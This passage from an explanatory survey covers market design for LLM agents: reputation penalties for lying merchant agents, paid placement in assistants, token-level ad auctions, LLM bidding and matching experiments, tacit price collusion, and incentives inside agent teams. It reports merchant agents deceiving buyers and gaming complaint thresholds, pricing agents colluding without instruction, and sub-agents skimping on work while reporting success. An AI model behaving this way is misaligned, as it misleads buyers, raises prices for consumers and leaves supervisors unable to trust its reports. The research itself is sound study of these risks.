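Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only the complaint rate. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as up to five stars. Sellers with more stars make more sales. After each round, the reputation recovers part of the way toward 1 and then falls by the penalty

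P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate and c sets the overall severity.

The threshold τ protects honest sellers. The platform assumes that the sellers with the fewest complaints are close to honest and sets τ somewhat above their complaint rate, at about 7.5% in the experiments. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Their value for λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe at five stars as at zero. The platform can't tell from complaints how much trust affects them, so this value of λ is an assumption.

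For example, suppose a five-star seller misleads half its buyers. One in five misled buyers complains, and so does one in twenty of the others. The complaint rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which is 5 points above the threshold. With c = 1, the penalty is 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, and the seller loses more than one star. An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5% and loses nothing.

The researchers tested the rule with real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Thirty LLM merchants competed over five rounds, and the researchers repeated this with 30 different sets of merchants and products. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers added the share of buyers who were misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. This total was lowest under the new rule with all four models. The new rule was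 also the only penalty under which honest sellers lost no sales this way.

| Policy | Sales an honest seller keeps |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Penalty proportional to complaints | 91% |
| Average weighted toward recent complaints | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Penalty once excess complaints add up to a limit | 96% |
| New rule without the threshold | 89% |
| New rule | 100% |

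The penalty moves sales away from sellers who lie, which protects buyers whether or not those sellers change their behaviour. It is also meant to stop sellers from lying by making it unprofitable, but the evidence for this effect is much weaker. On its own, the penalty barely changed how often the merchants lied. They lied less only when the researchers added a note to a merchant's prompt after its reputation fell, saying that the last change to the listing was hurting its score and sales and telling the merchant to reverse it. With a version of the note that stayed in the prompt, the rate of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

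Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants that lost no reputation never received the note and went on lying. But they also report that a note shown in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording therefore seems to explain much of the effect, and the merchants may simply be following an instruction. Explaining the penalty in the prompt from the start had less effect, and about half the added claims were still false.

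A platform can't edit outside merchants' prompts, but it could send them a similar warning. The merchants' owners would also have a reason to add the note themselves, because they lose money when sales fall. In practice, the penalty may influence owners more than it influences their agents.

A calculating seller could lie just enough to stay at the threshold. If p is the share of misled buyers who complain, q the share of other buyers who complain, and the threshold is (1 + m)q, the seller can mislead a share

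f = mq / (p − q)

of its buyers without any penalty. In the earlier example, p is 20%, q is 5% and m is 0.5, so the seller can mislead one buyer in six. The researchers told LLM merchants to try this strategy, and they failed. They made so many false claims that their reputations collapsed, though they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

Yang and colleagues did not include rivals who file false complaints, or sellers who reopen under a new name after losing their stars. Both are obvious responses to a rule that relies on complaints, and a platform would have to deal with them before using it.

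### When the agent's operator earns from placement

Sellers can also try to pay for the agent's choice. The operator then has its own reason to prefer one product over another, even if every listing is true. Suppose a shopping assistant can recommend laptop A, which would leave the shopper $30 better off and pays the operator a commission of $2, or laptop B, which would leave the shopper $20 better off and pays $8. Let w be what the operator expects to earn later from each dollar of the shopper's gain, for instance because satisfied shoppers return. It does better by recommending B if

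8 + 20w > 2 + 30w,

which is true when w is below 0.60. Shoppers who can't tell that B was the worse choice won't leave because of it, so w may well be low. The participants in Project Deal, who did not notice when they had the weaker agent, are a discouraging precedent. If w is 0.2, A's seller can win back the recommendation only by raising its commission above $6, and it would probably pass some of that on to customers.

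This is the danger with the "bowling-shoe" agents that platforms lend to their customers. LaMontagne notes in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that such an agent may never show a competitor's product, even if it suits the user better. Users could avoid this by bringing their own agents, but platforms can try to keep those out. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon.

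Paid placement in general-purpose assistants became a real business in 2026. On February 9, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or the cheapest subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and had reached 89 countries by late October (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). Google also runs ads inside its AI-written search answers (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026).

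OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". EconoTimes describes how the company keeps ads separate from answers. One system writes the answer, and another, with its own models and code, searches for ads that fit the conversation. A language model nominates candidates, and an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The labeled ad goes below the answer. Under this design, a seller in the laptop example can pay to change the ad but not the recommendation.

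If it works as described, this separation deals with the most direct conflict of interest. But users can't check it, and the company that earns from the ads also decides how to train the model that writes the answers. The ad rules can also change. In February, OpenAI said that it would put the most relevant ad first when several fit, but in October EconoTimes reported that an auction sets the placement after a check for relevance. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now also bid for space in ChatGPT through the software of two advertising companies.

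According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, the ad system also draws on the user's current conversation and, depending on their country and settings, their wider ChatGPT history. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats. But advertisers may learn more about users through Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Such an agent works for the advertiser, so a user who tells it their budget is in the same position as a buyer whose agent reveals its price limit.

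An operator could also instruct its model to favour sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models under such instructions, repeating an earlier study, and found that a short request from the user for a comparison table removed the bias in all of them. This remedy did not apply to sponsored products that could harm the user. A table also can't help if the operator has removed the better products before the list reaches the model.

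### Auctioning the words of an ad

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction that lets several advertisers pay to influence the same generated text, in a space that a website or chatbot reserves for advertising. Suppose an airline and a hotel both want to reach people planning a trip to Hawaii. A normal auction would give the whole space to one of them, but an LLM can write a single ad that mentions both.

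The auction works one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and an LLM writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Each advertiser supplies a model and a bid, which is a single number. At each step, every model receives the text so far and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The auctioneer combines these into one set of probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and charges the advertisers. This repeats until the token drawn is one that marks the end of the text.

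The simplest way to combine the proposals is to average them, weighted by the bids. *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example with three advertisers who bid 1, 2 and 2. The advertisers' models give the word "Large" probabilities of 80%, 100% and 0%, respectively. The combined probability is (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5, or 56%.

To set payments, the auctioneer needs to know each advertiser's preferences, but an advertiser's model gives only its target, the token probabilities the advertiser likes most. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume only that an advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if every token's probability is closer to the target and on the same side of it as in the other set. If the target for two words is 60% and 40%, the advertiser prefers 70% and 30% to 80% and 20%. The assumption doesn't determine whether the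 advertiser prefers 50% and 50% to 80% and 20%, because those probabilities are on opposite sides of the target.

A method of combining proposals is monotone if an advertiser never gets a result it likes less by bidding more. The weighted average is monotone, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, another natural method, is not. For example, suppose two advertisers both want a certain token to have a probability of 50%. For two other tokens, one advertiser wants 40% and 10%, and the other wants 10% and 40%. If they bid the same amount, averaging the logarithms raises the first token's probability to 56%.

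Monotonicity makes second-price payments possible. Suppose the next word will be either "Alpha", the airline, or "Beta", the hotel. Alpha's model gives its own name a probability of 90%, and Beta's model gives Alpha's name 20%. Beta bids 1 and Alpha bids b, so the word is "Alpha" with probability

q(b) = (0.9b + 0.2) / (b + 1).

If Alpha also bids 1, the probability of writing "Alpha" is 55%. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Alpha" if the number is at most 0.55. If the number is 0.1, Alpha's name would have appeared even with a bid of zero, so Alpha pays nothing. If it is 0.5, Alpha needed to bid at least 0.75 for its name to appear, so it pays 0.75. If it is 0.7, the word is "Beta" and Alpha pays nothing. As in Vickrey's auction, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same result. Such a bid exists because, for any given draw, raising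 Alpha's bid can change the word from "Beta" to "Alpha" but never from "Alpha" to "Beta".

On average, Alpha pays the integral of q(b) − q(x) for x from 0 to b. The last column of the table assumes that the word is worth 1 to Alpha, as long as its probability doesn't exceed Alpha's target of 90%.

| Alpha's bid | Chance of "Alpha" | Average payment | Average gain over bidding 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
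| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Alpha does best by bidding exactly what the word is worth to it.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues tried the auction with a modified version of Google's Bard, an early chatbot, and list the resulting ads in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*. With the weighted average, the text mentioned only the airline when the airline's share of the bids was 100%, both companies when its share was between 40% and 75%, and only the hotel when its share was 25% or less. Some ads included a discount or a $1,000 package that neither advertiser's prompt had mentioned. A company could be held to such an offer, so a real auction would need a check on the finished text.

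The design's greatest weakness is that it gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly but assumes that they also supply honest models. Suppose Alpha still bids 1 but supplies a model that gives its own name a probability of 100% instead of 90%. The chance of "Alpha" rises from 55% to 60%, and Alpha's average gain from 0.21 to 0.25. This is the same problem as in the budget example, where an agent that wants 60 reports 150 because the rule takes an average. An advertiser can easily tell its model to mention the brand as often as possible. Dütting and colleagues doubt that advertisers could manipulate their models effectively, because it is hard to predict how changing the odds of individual words will affect the whole text, but this reasoning applies only to subtler changes.

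The analysis also covers only one token at a time, while an advertiser cares about the finished ad. The auction also ignores the reader's preferences. This matters less in a labelled ad than it would in a recommendation, where advertisers would be bidding on what the assistant tells its user. *LERA* (2026) describes a later auction for chatbots that takes some account of the reader. An LLM scores how relevant each ad is to the conversation, and the auction combines these scores with the bids, under payment rules meant to make advertisers bid honestly. Advertisers compete for a place in the answer instead of for individual words, which is closer to how search engines sell ads.

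## Auctions, matching and repeated pricing: whether LLM agents respond to incentives as theory assumes

The VCG auction extends the second-price rule from one object to any decision that participants can put a value on. Each participant reports what every possible decision is worth to it, and the auctioneer chooses the decision d* with the highest total. Participant i then pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ(d*),

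where rⱼ(d*) is participant j's reported value for the chosen decision, the sum covers everyone except i, and W₋ᵢ is the highest total the others could have reached without i. The payment equals the loss that i's presence causes the others.

In the earlier auction for computer time, an hour was worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Suppose the operator now has two identical hours and each agent wants one. A and B win, and each pays 4.

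| Agent | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 + 7 = 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Participant i's gain is its true value for the decision minus the payment, or

[vᵢ(d*) + Σⱼ rⱼ(d*)] − W₋ᵢ.

Participant i can't change W₋ᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports. The bracketed part is the total the auctioneer maximises when i reports honestly, so no false report can make it larger.

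If each winner instead paid the next bid below its own, A would pay 7 and B would pay 4. A could then lower its bid to 5, still win an hour and pay only 4.

When agents want several items together, a bidder can exploit VCG by using more than one account. Suppose D and E each need both hours or none, and the pair is worth 15 to D and 12 to E. If both are honest, D wins and pays 12. But E can open two accounts and bid 15 from each for a single hour, so that their total of 30 beats D's 15. VCG charges each account for the value the other bidders lose because of its bid. If one account were removed, the highest total value for the remaining bidders would be 15, which is what they already get, so each account pays nothing. Agents are easy to copy, so a platform that sells packages this way needs to know who is behind each account.

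### Whether agents notice that honesty pays

The main objection to relying on such rules is that LLM agents aren't the rational players the theory assumes. An agent that misunderstands a strategy-proof rule may bid something other than its value. If B bids 3 in the auction for two hours, C gets the second hour. B loses its gain of 3, and welfare falls from 17 to 14.

A and C still do best by being honest. In a first-price auction, by contrast, one agent's mistakes change what every other agent should bid. Agents therefore need less rationality under strategy-proof rules than under most others. A principal can also avoid the problem altogether by having ordinary software submit the true value, so the objection matters when the model itself chooses the bid.

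Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether LLM agents respond to incentives as theory assumes by running an auction for one item among three bidders, 30 times each with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In their example, the item is worth 40, 65 and 90 to the bidders, so the third should win and pay 65. The right bidder won in every trial with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid always matched the bidder's true value, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one trial, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

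None of those errors cost anything if the runner-up bid 65, but with a runner-up at 80, a bid of 75 would have given up a gain of 10. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that a company monitoring only efficiency would have seen no difference between the models. It could swap one for the other without noticing that its agents bid differently. The test is narrow, since Scout bid exactly 90 every time, which suggests that the 30 trials repeated a single case.

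### Sealed bids and rising prices

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked whether an easier format would help. Three LLM bidders competed for a prize worth a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $49 to each, with every value equally likely. One format was a sealed-bid second-price auction. The other was an ascending clock auction, in which the price rose by 50 cents at a time and each bidder chose whether to stay or leave without learning when others left. The last bidder won and paid the price at which the second-to-last had left. If bidders are honest, both formats produce the same winner and essentially the same price.

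| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average exit price minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed format, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to bid too much. Every model bid closer to its true value in the clock format. But that format may hide some errors, because the auction ends when one bidder is left, so we can't observe how long the winner would have stayed in.

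A bidder loses little from a small error in this auction. Against two rivals that bid their true values, a bidder with a value of $40 gives up about 4% of its average gain by bidding $35, and 32% by bidding $25. The averages therefore greatly understate the harm from sealed bids that were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. Most of these larger errors disappeared in the clock auction.

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li gave a theoretical reason for the difference. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. The clock auction meets this condition. If an agent values the item at $30 and the price is $20, it gets nothing by leaving, and the worst it can get by staying until $30 is also nothing. Once the price passes $30, leaving gives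 it zero, while staying can only bring zero or a loss.

The sealed-bid auction fails the test. An honest bid of $30 may win nothing, while a bid of $25 may win at a price of $1 and gain $29. To see that $30 is still the better bid, the agent must compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

### One habit for every payment rule

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids. Zhu and colleagues also ran auctions in which the winner paid its own bid or the third-highest bid, to test whether the models responded to the payment rule at all. The table gives the bid as a share of value, along with the equilibrium for three risk-neutral bidders with uniformly distributed values.

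| Winner pays | Equilibrium | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Second-highest bid | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Third-highest bid | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The right bid triples from the first row to the last, but the models' bids barely change, and Gemma's go down. The agents applied the same habit to every auction rather than making small errors in an otherwise rational calculation, which is strong evidence for the objection.

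A sentence in the prompt can bring LLM agents' bids closer to what the item is worth to them. When Zhu and colleagues told bidders that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens when a bid wins and when it loses cut it to $1.29. Both comparisons were among the four that the researchers treated as primary, and both were statistically significant, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts tested.

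Other prompts made bidding worse. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do increased the average bidding error by about 77 cents, and telling them to be risk-averse increased it by $1.51. A principal who tells an agent to be careful with money may therefore get worse results in an auction where honest bidding carries no risk.

The bidders' plans were a poor guide to which prompts worked. One sentence in the prompt improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. When the prompt told bidders to consider the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned the worst case rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not improve detectably.

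The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhu and colleagues chose them partly because they still made mistakes. They report that more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, already bid close to honestly. Another model, used as a judge, classified 45% of the newer models' plans as explaining why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% for the original four. The objection is therefore much weaker for second-price auctions.

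But this auction is a standard textbook example, and a model may have learned the answer without being able to work out the right bid under an unfamiliar rule. A company that invents its own payment rule can't assume that agents will understand it, even if it is strategy-proof. The company would be wise to explain in the rules why honest bidding is safe, and then check whether agents bid honestly.

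### Three matching procedures on one example

Many allocations, such as school admissions, don't use prices, so designers can't use payments to make agents honest and rely on matching procedures instead. Suppose agents for three applicants, Ana, Ben and Cara, submit rankings of three employers, X, Y and Z, with one job each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
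| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cara | X | Z | Y |
| X | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| Y | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| Z | Ana | Ben | Cara |

In deferred acceptance, each employer holds its best applicant so far and rejects the others. Ana applies to Y, while Ben and Cara apply to X. X holds Cara and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to Y, which prefers him to Ana and rejects her. Ana applies to X, which prefers her to Cara, and Cara ends up at Z. Each applicant gets their second choice. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current match.

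Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping jobs. The swap would break stability, because Cara wants X and X prefers her to Ben. But Cara gained nothing by applying to X. Her application only pushed Ben out and set off the chain that later pushed her out too.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance removes such interruptions. It finds the last case in which an employer tentatively accepted an applicant, rejected someone else in that applicant's favor, and later rejected the applicant too. It deletes that employer from the applicant's list, runs deferred acceptance again, and repeats the process until no interruptions remain. With X deleted from Cara's list, all three applications succeed immediately. Ana gets Y, Ben gets X and Cara still gets Z.

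In top trading cycles, each applicant points to their favourite employer and each employer points to its favourite applicant. Ana points to Y, Y to Cara, Cara to X, and X back to Ana. Each applicant in such a loop gets the employer they point to. Ana therefore gets Y, Cara gets X, and Ben takes what is left.

| Procedure | Ana | Ben | Cara | Pair that would rather match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | X (2nd choice) | Y (2nd) | Z (2nd) | None |
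| Efficiency-adjusted version | Y (1st) | X (1st) | Z (2nd) | Cara and X |
| Top trading cycles | Y (1st) | Z (3rd) | X (1st) | Ben and Y |

The last two results are efficient for applicants, meaning no applicant can do better without another doing worse. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are strategy-proof for applicants, but the efficiency-adjusted version isn't. Suppose Cara falsely ranks Y second. Under deferred acceptance, she then gets Y, which is really her last choice. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the last interruption is now Ben's at Y, so the procedure deletes Y from Ben's list, and Cara gets X. She does better by lying, but she would have to know a good deal about the other rankings to find the right lie.

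### Matching markets with LLM agents

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared matching mechanisms with free negotiation. Five agents on one side sought partners among five on the other, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The study used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

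In free negotiation, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds with partners either assigned at random or chosen by the applicants. Under the matching procedures, each applicant submitted one ranking. One of these procedures was random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order.

| Result | Negotiation, random partners | Negotiation, chosen partners | Matching procedure |
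|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | At most 60% | Mostly below 70% | At least 86% (deferred acceptance) |
| Efficient for applicants | At most 46% | Mostly below 70% | At least 99% (random serial dictatorship) |

Negotiation with chosen partners did as well as deferred acceptance in a few settings, with stability of 99% or 100%, but its success depended heavily on the preferences involved. The experiment's design accounts for part of the procedures' advantage. In negotiation, agents on both sides had to make good decisions, while the procedures apparently used the employers' true rankings. No stable procedure is strategy-proof for both sides, so employers' agents might have found ways to gain by misreporting those rankings if they had submitted them themselves.

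The researchers also counted how often applicants submitted their exact true rankings, and compared this with earlier experiments on people.

| Procedure | LLM agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows use the same preferences and instructions as the experiment with people, and cover the two sets of preferences under which participants could benefit from lying in the efficiency-adjusted version. The last row compares studies with different instructions. Although the efficiency-adjusted version sometimes rewards lying, people were more honest in it than in deferred acceptance. LLM agents were more honest in deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts.

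Hoshino and colleagues also tested the Boston mechanism, once used for the city's schools, in which every acceptance is final. In the three-by-three example, Ben would apply to X, lose to Cara, and find Y already taken by Ana. He would get Y by falsely ranking it first. The agents lied often when it helped them, and those that misreported their preferences often ended up with better partners. A habit of honesty alone therefore doesn't explain their high rates of truth-telling under the other procedure. Unlike the bidders that used one habit for every auction, these agents responded to the rules.

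The agents were less successful with complicated rules, and lying in the efficiency-adjusted version often left them worse off. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, yet truth-telling rates with Gemini were mostly between 70% and 90%. In some job-market settings, fewer than half the outcomes under top trading cycles were efficient. Agents also lied more when the researchers described the same problem as a job market rather than a school market.

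Some agents named the procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish clear explanations of their mechanisms so that future models learn them. This might help with a national school-admissions system, but a company would probably have to explain its internal rule in the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues tried such explanations with their four older models, which ordered 4.2% of school pairs wrongly on average under deferred acceptance. Telling the models that a rejection only sends an application to the next school cut this to 0.2%. They also replaced the full ranking with yes-or-no questions about one school at a time, a format that is obviously strategy-proof for the school priorities they used. Their May draft, *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (2026), described the results as near-perfect, but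 its measure missed some wrong answers. In the corrected September version, Claude 3.5 Haiku erred in 8.2% of its decisions and Gemma in 1.4%, while GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors.

### How punishment keeps prices high

Agents that respond well to incentives can also create a problem for the designer. In the tests so far, each auction or match was separate, but shops set prices repeatedly and can react to what their rivals did last time.

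Suppose two shops buy the same cable for $6, and 100 customers a day will pay up to $10 for it. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. If the shops competed for only one day, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $6. If they both charge $10 every day, each earns $200 a day. A shop that drops its price to $9.99 takes all the customers and earns $399 that day, but the other shop may respond by charging $6 from then on, and then neither earns anything.

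Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit tomorrow. Charging $10 forever is worth 200/(1 − δ) to each shop, and undercutting is worth about 400. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if

200/(1 − δ) ≥ 400,

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. The punishment needn't last forever. If δ is 0.9, two days at $6 cost the undercutting shop 200 × (0.9 + 0.81) = $342, which is more than the extra $200 it made. The shops don't have to communicate, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion.

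Repetition weakens strategy-proof auctions too. Suppose agents A and B bid every day in a second-price auction for one hour of computer time, worth 10 to A and 7 to B. If both bid their true values, A wins every day, pays 7 and gains 3, while B gains nothing. If they take turns bidding zero, A gains an average of 5 a day and B gains 3.5, and the operator earns nothing. If one agent breaks the pattern, the other can punish it by going back to honest bids.

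### Pricing agents that weren't told to collude

Economists have worried since about 2015 that pricing programs might learn to keep prices above the competitive level, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the experimental work to Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, can learn to do this in a repeated pricing game.

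Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer were the first to test LLMs for the same behaviour, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Innocuous-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went, partly because the agents tried to avoid price wars.

Later experiments found similar behaviour. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers, and some models kept prices above the competitive equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLM firms sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The firms divided the products between themselves without exchanging messages.

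Agents may charge more than the competitive price because each would punish the other for cutting its price, or because each tends to keep a profit margin, as Zhu and colleagues' bidders did. A researcher can tell the two apart by making one agent cut its price. If the other retaliates and both later return to the high price, the threat of punishment is probably keeping prices high. If the other doesn't react, any new seller can take its customers by charging less, and competition may bring prices down without new rules.

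*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using identical or nearly identical agents in simple markets. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the cable example, keeping the price at $10 forever is worth 200/0.6, or about $333, to a shop with a δ of 0.4, so it takes the $400 instead. Collusion could survive if the patient shop let the impatient one serve 60 of the 100 customers, but the shops would have to settle on this uneven split without discussing it.

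An LLM agent has no natural level of patience. A prompt to maximise this week's profit may make it act as if the discount factor δ were low, and a prompt to maximise long-run profit may make it act as if δ were high. Two companies that use the same model and write similar prompts could end up with equally patient agents by accident.

It is hard to say how much of this happens in real markets. *Institutional AI* notes that automated repricing is already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. But the evidence on LLM pricing comes from simulated markets with few sellers and no new entrants.

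### Market rules that make collusion harder

More sellers make undercutting more attractive. With n shops in the cable example, each earns 400/n a day at the high price, so collusion requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/n. If δ is 0.9, collusion fails with more than ten shops.

Slower detection has a similar effect. If the other shop takes k days to react, the undercutting shop collects $400 a day until then, and collusion requires δᵏ to be at least 1/2. At a δ of 0.9, collusion is sustainable with a delay of six days but not seven. A platform could therefore try to prevent it by hiding each shop's prices from its rivals for a week. But the platform can't easily do this while showing the prices to customers, and a shop whose sales suddenly drop to zero can guess that a rival has undercut it.

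Both remedies also depend on companies being impatient. A company that discounts future profits at 5% a year would keep colluding unless the delay exceeded about 14 years. Real collusion often breaks down sooner because demand changes and shops misread each other's prices, but a platform can't count on that.

A platform can do more by rewarding price cuts directly. Suppose it sends all customers to the first shop that cuts its price to $9, for as long as that shop doesn't raise it again. The shop earns $300 a day instead of $200, and its rival can't take the customers back by charging $6. Even an infinitely patient shop would then break the collusion. But customers miss any lower price the rival offers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) shows in theory that rules of this kind have large benefits even with infinitely patient sellers,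 though its simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that the rules may need to take past prices into account.

However, the platform's operator has to want lower prices. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when sellers collude, at least if customers keep buying.

The law offers limited help because it mostly targets agreements between competitors, and two agents that independently expect retaliation haven't agreed to anything. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It could apply to competing shops that deliberately adopted the same pricing service to keep prices up, but it is less likely to cover shops whose separate agents learned to avoid a price war.

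*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a position paper that argues for another possibility, certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. A certification test would have to run agents against each other for many rounds, because an agent that competes hard against a rival whose price is fixed may still keep its own price high against a rival that retaliates.

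## Delegation inside one company's team of agents

Agents that trade or negotiate usually have different aims because they serve different owners. A company that runs all its own agents can write the same goal into every prompt, which is why the invoice-processing team failed the four-part test. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that incentive problems can arise even in such a team.

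A supervising agent splits a job into subtasks, gives each to a sub-agent and combines the answers. Economists call this a principal-agent problem if the party doing the work knows things that the party delegating it doesn't, and may want something else. For example, a sub-agent asked to check whether a supplier is solvent might read only some of the supplier's accounts and answer "solvent". The supervisor can't tell from that answer whether the sub-agent skipped the last ten pages.

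Rauba and colleagues describe three sources of private information. The first is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The accounts are in the sub-agent's window, but only the answer reaches the supervisor's. A supervisor that read everything its sub-agents read could run out of space, and delegating would save little work. The second is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. People can inspect the weights but can rarely work out what they do. The third is the model's reasoning, which the supervisor usually doesn't see. Any explanation a sub-agent gives afterwards may not match how it reached its answer.

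The owner can often store what a sub-agent read, and sometimes its reasoning, so the owner can check this information, though doing so takes a lot of work. Neither the owner nor the sub-agent can interpret the sub-agent's weights, so no reward for honesty can make the sub-agent report what they encode.

Private information does little harm if everyone has the same goal. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued hidden goals, but a conflict can also arise from ordinary training, as when a sub-agent stops reading early because it was rewarded for short answers.

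### Paying for care that nobody sees

An example from Rauba and colleagues about a gold miner also fits a sub-agent. Careful work succeeds with probability 2/3 and careless work with probability 1/3. Care costs the agent 10, and the supervisor sees only whether the work succeeded. If the agent gets the same payment either way, it does best to be careless. If it gets a reward b for success, care is worthwhile when

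(2/3)b − 10 ≥ (1/3)b,

which means that b must be at least 30. The agent earns this reward two thirds of the time, so it costs the company 20 on average. A company that could see whether the agent was careful would have to pay only 10. The less the result reveals about care, the larger the reward must be. If care raised the chance of success only from 1/3 to 1/2, b would have to be at least 60.

The company can avoid the extra expense by also punishing failure. A reward of 20 for success and a penalty of 10 for failure motivate the agent as well as a reward of 30 with no penalty, but cost only 10 on average. A human worker may refuse such a contract or be unable to pay the penalty, whereas subtracting points when training a model is as easy as adding them.

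### What a model can gain or lose

Taking more care mostly means using more computing. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) measures an agent's effort in units that can be converted to tokens, calls to other software or seconds of processor time. The company pays for these, so the agent has a reason to save them only if something makes it act as if it were paying. For example, training may have penalised long answers, or the agent may have a fixed token budget, so that reading one document carefully leaves fewer tokens for the next.

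The reward could be a training signal, the score that determines which behaviour is reinforced. It could also be future assignments, if the supervisor sends more work to agents that succeed. This helps even if the agents don't care about getting work, because careless agents get less of it. A larger token budget could also be a reward, but only for an agent that acts to get one.

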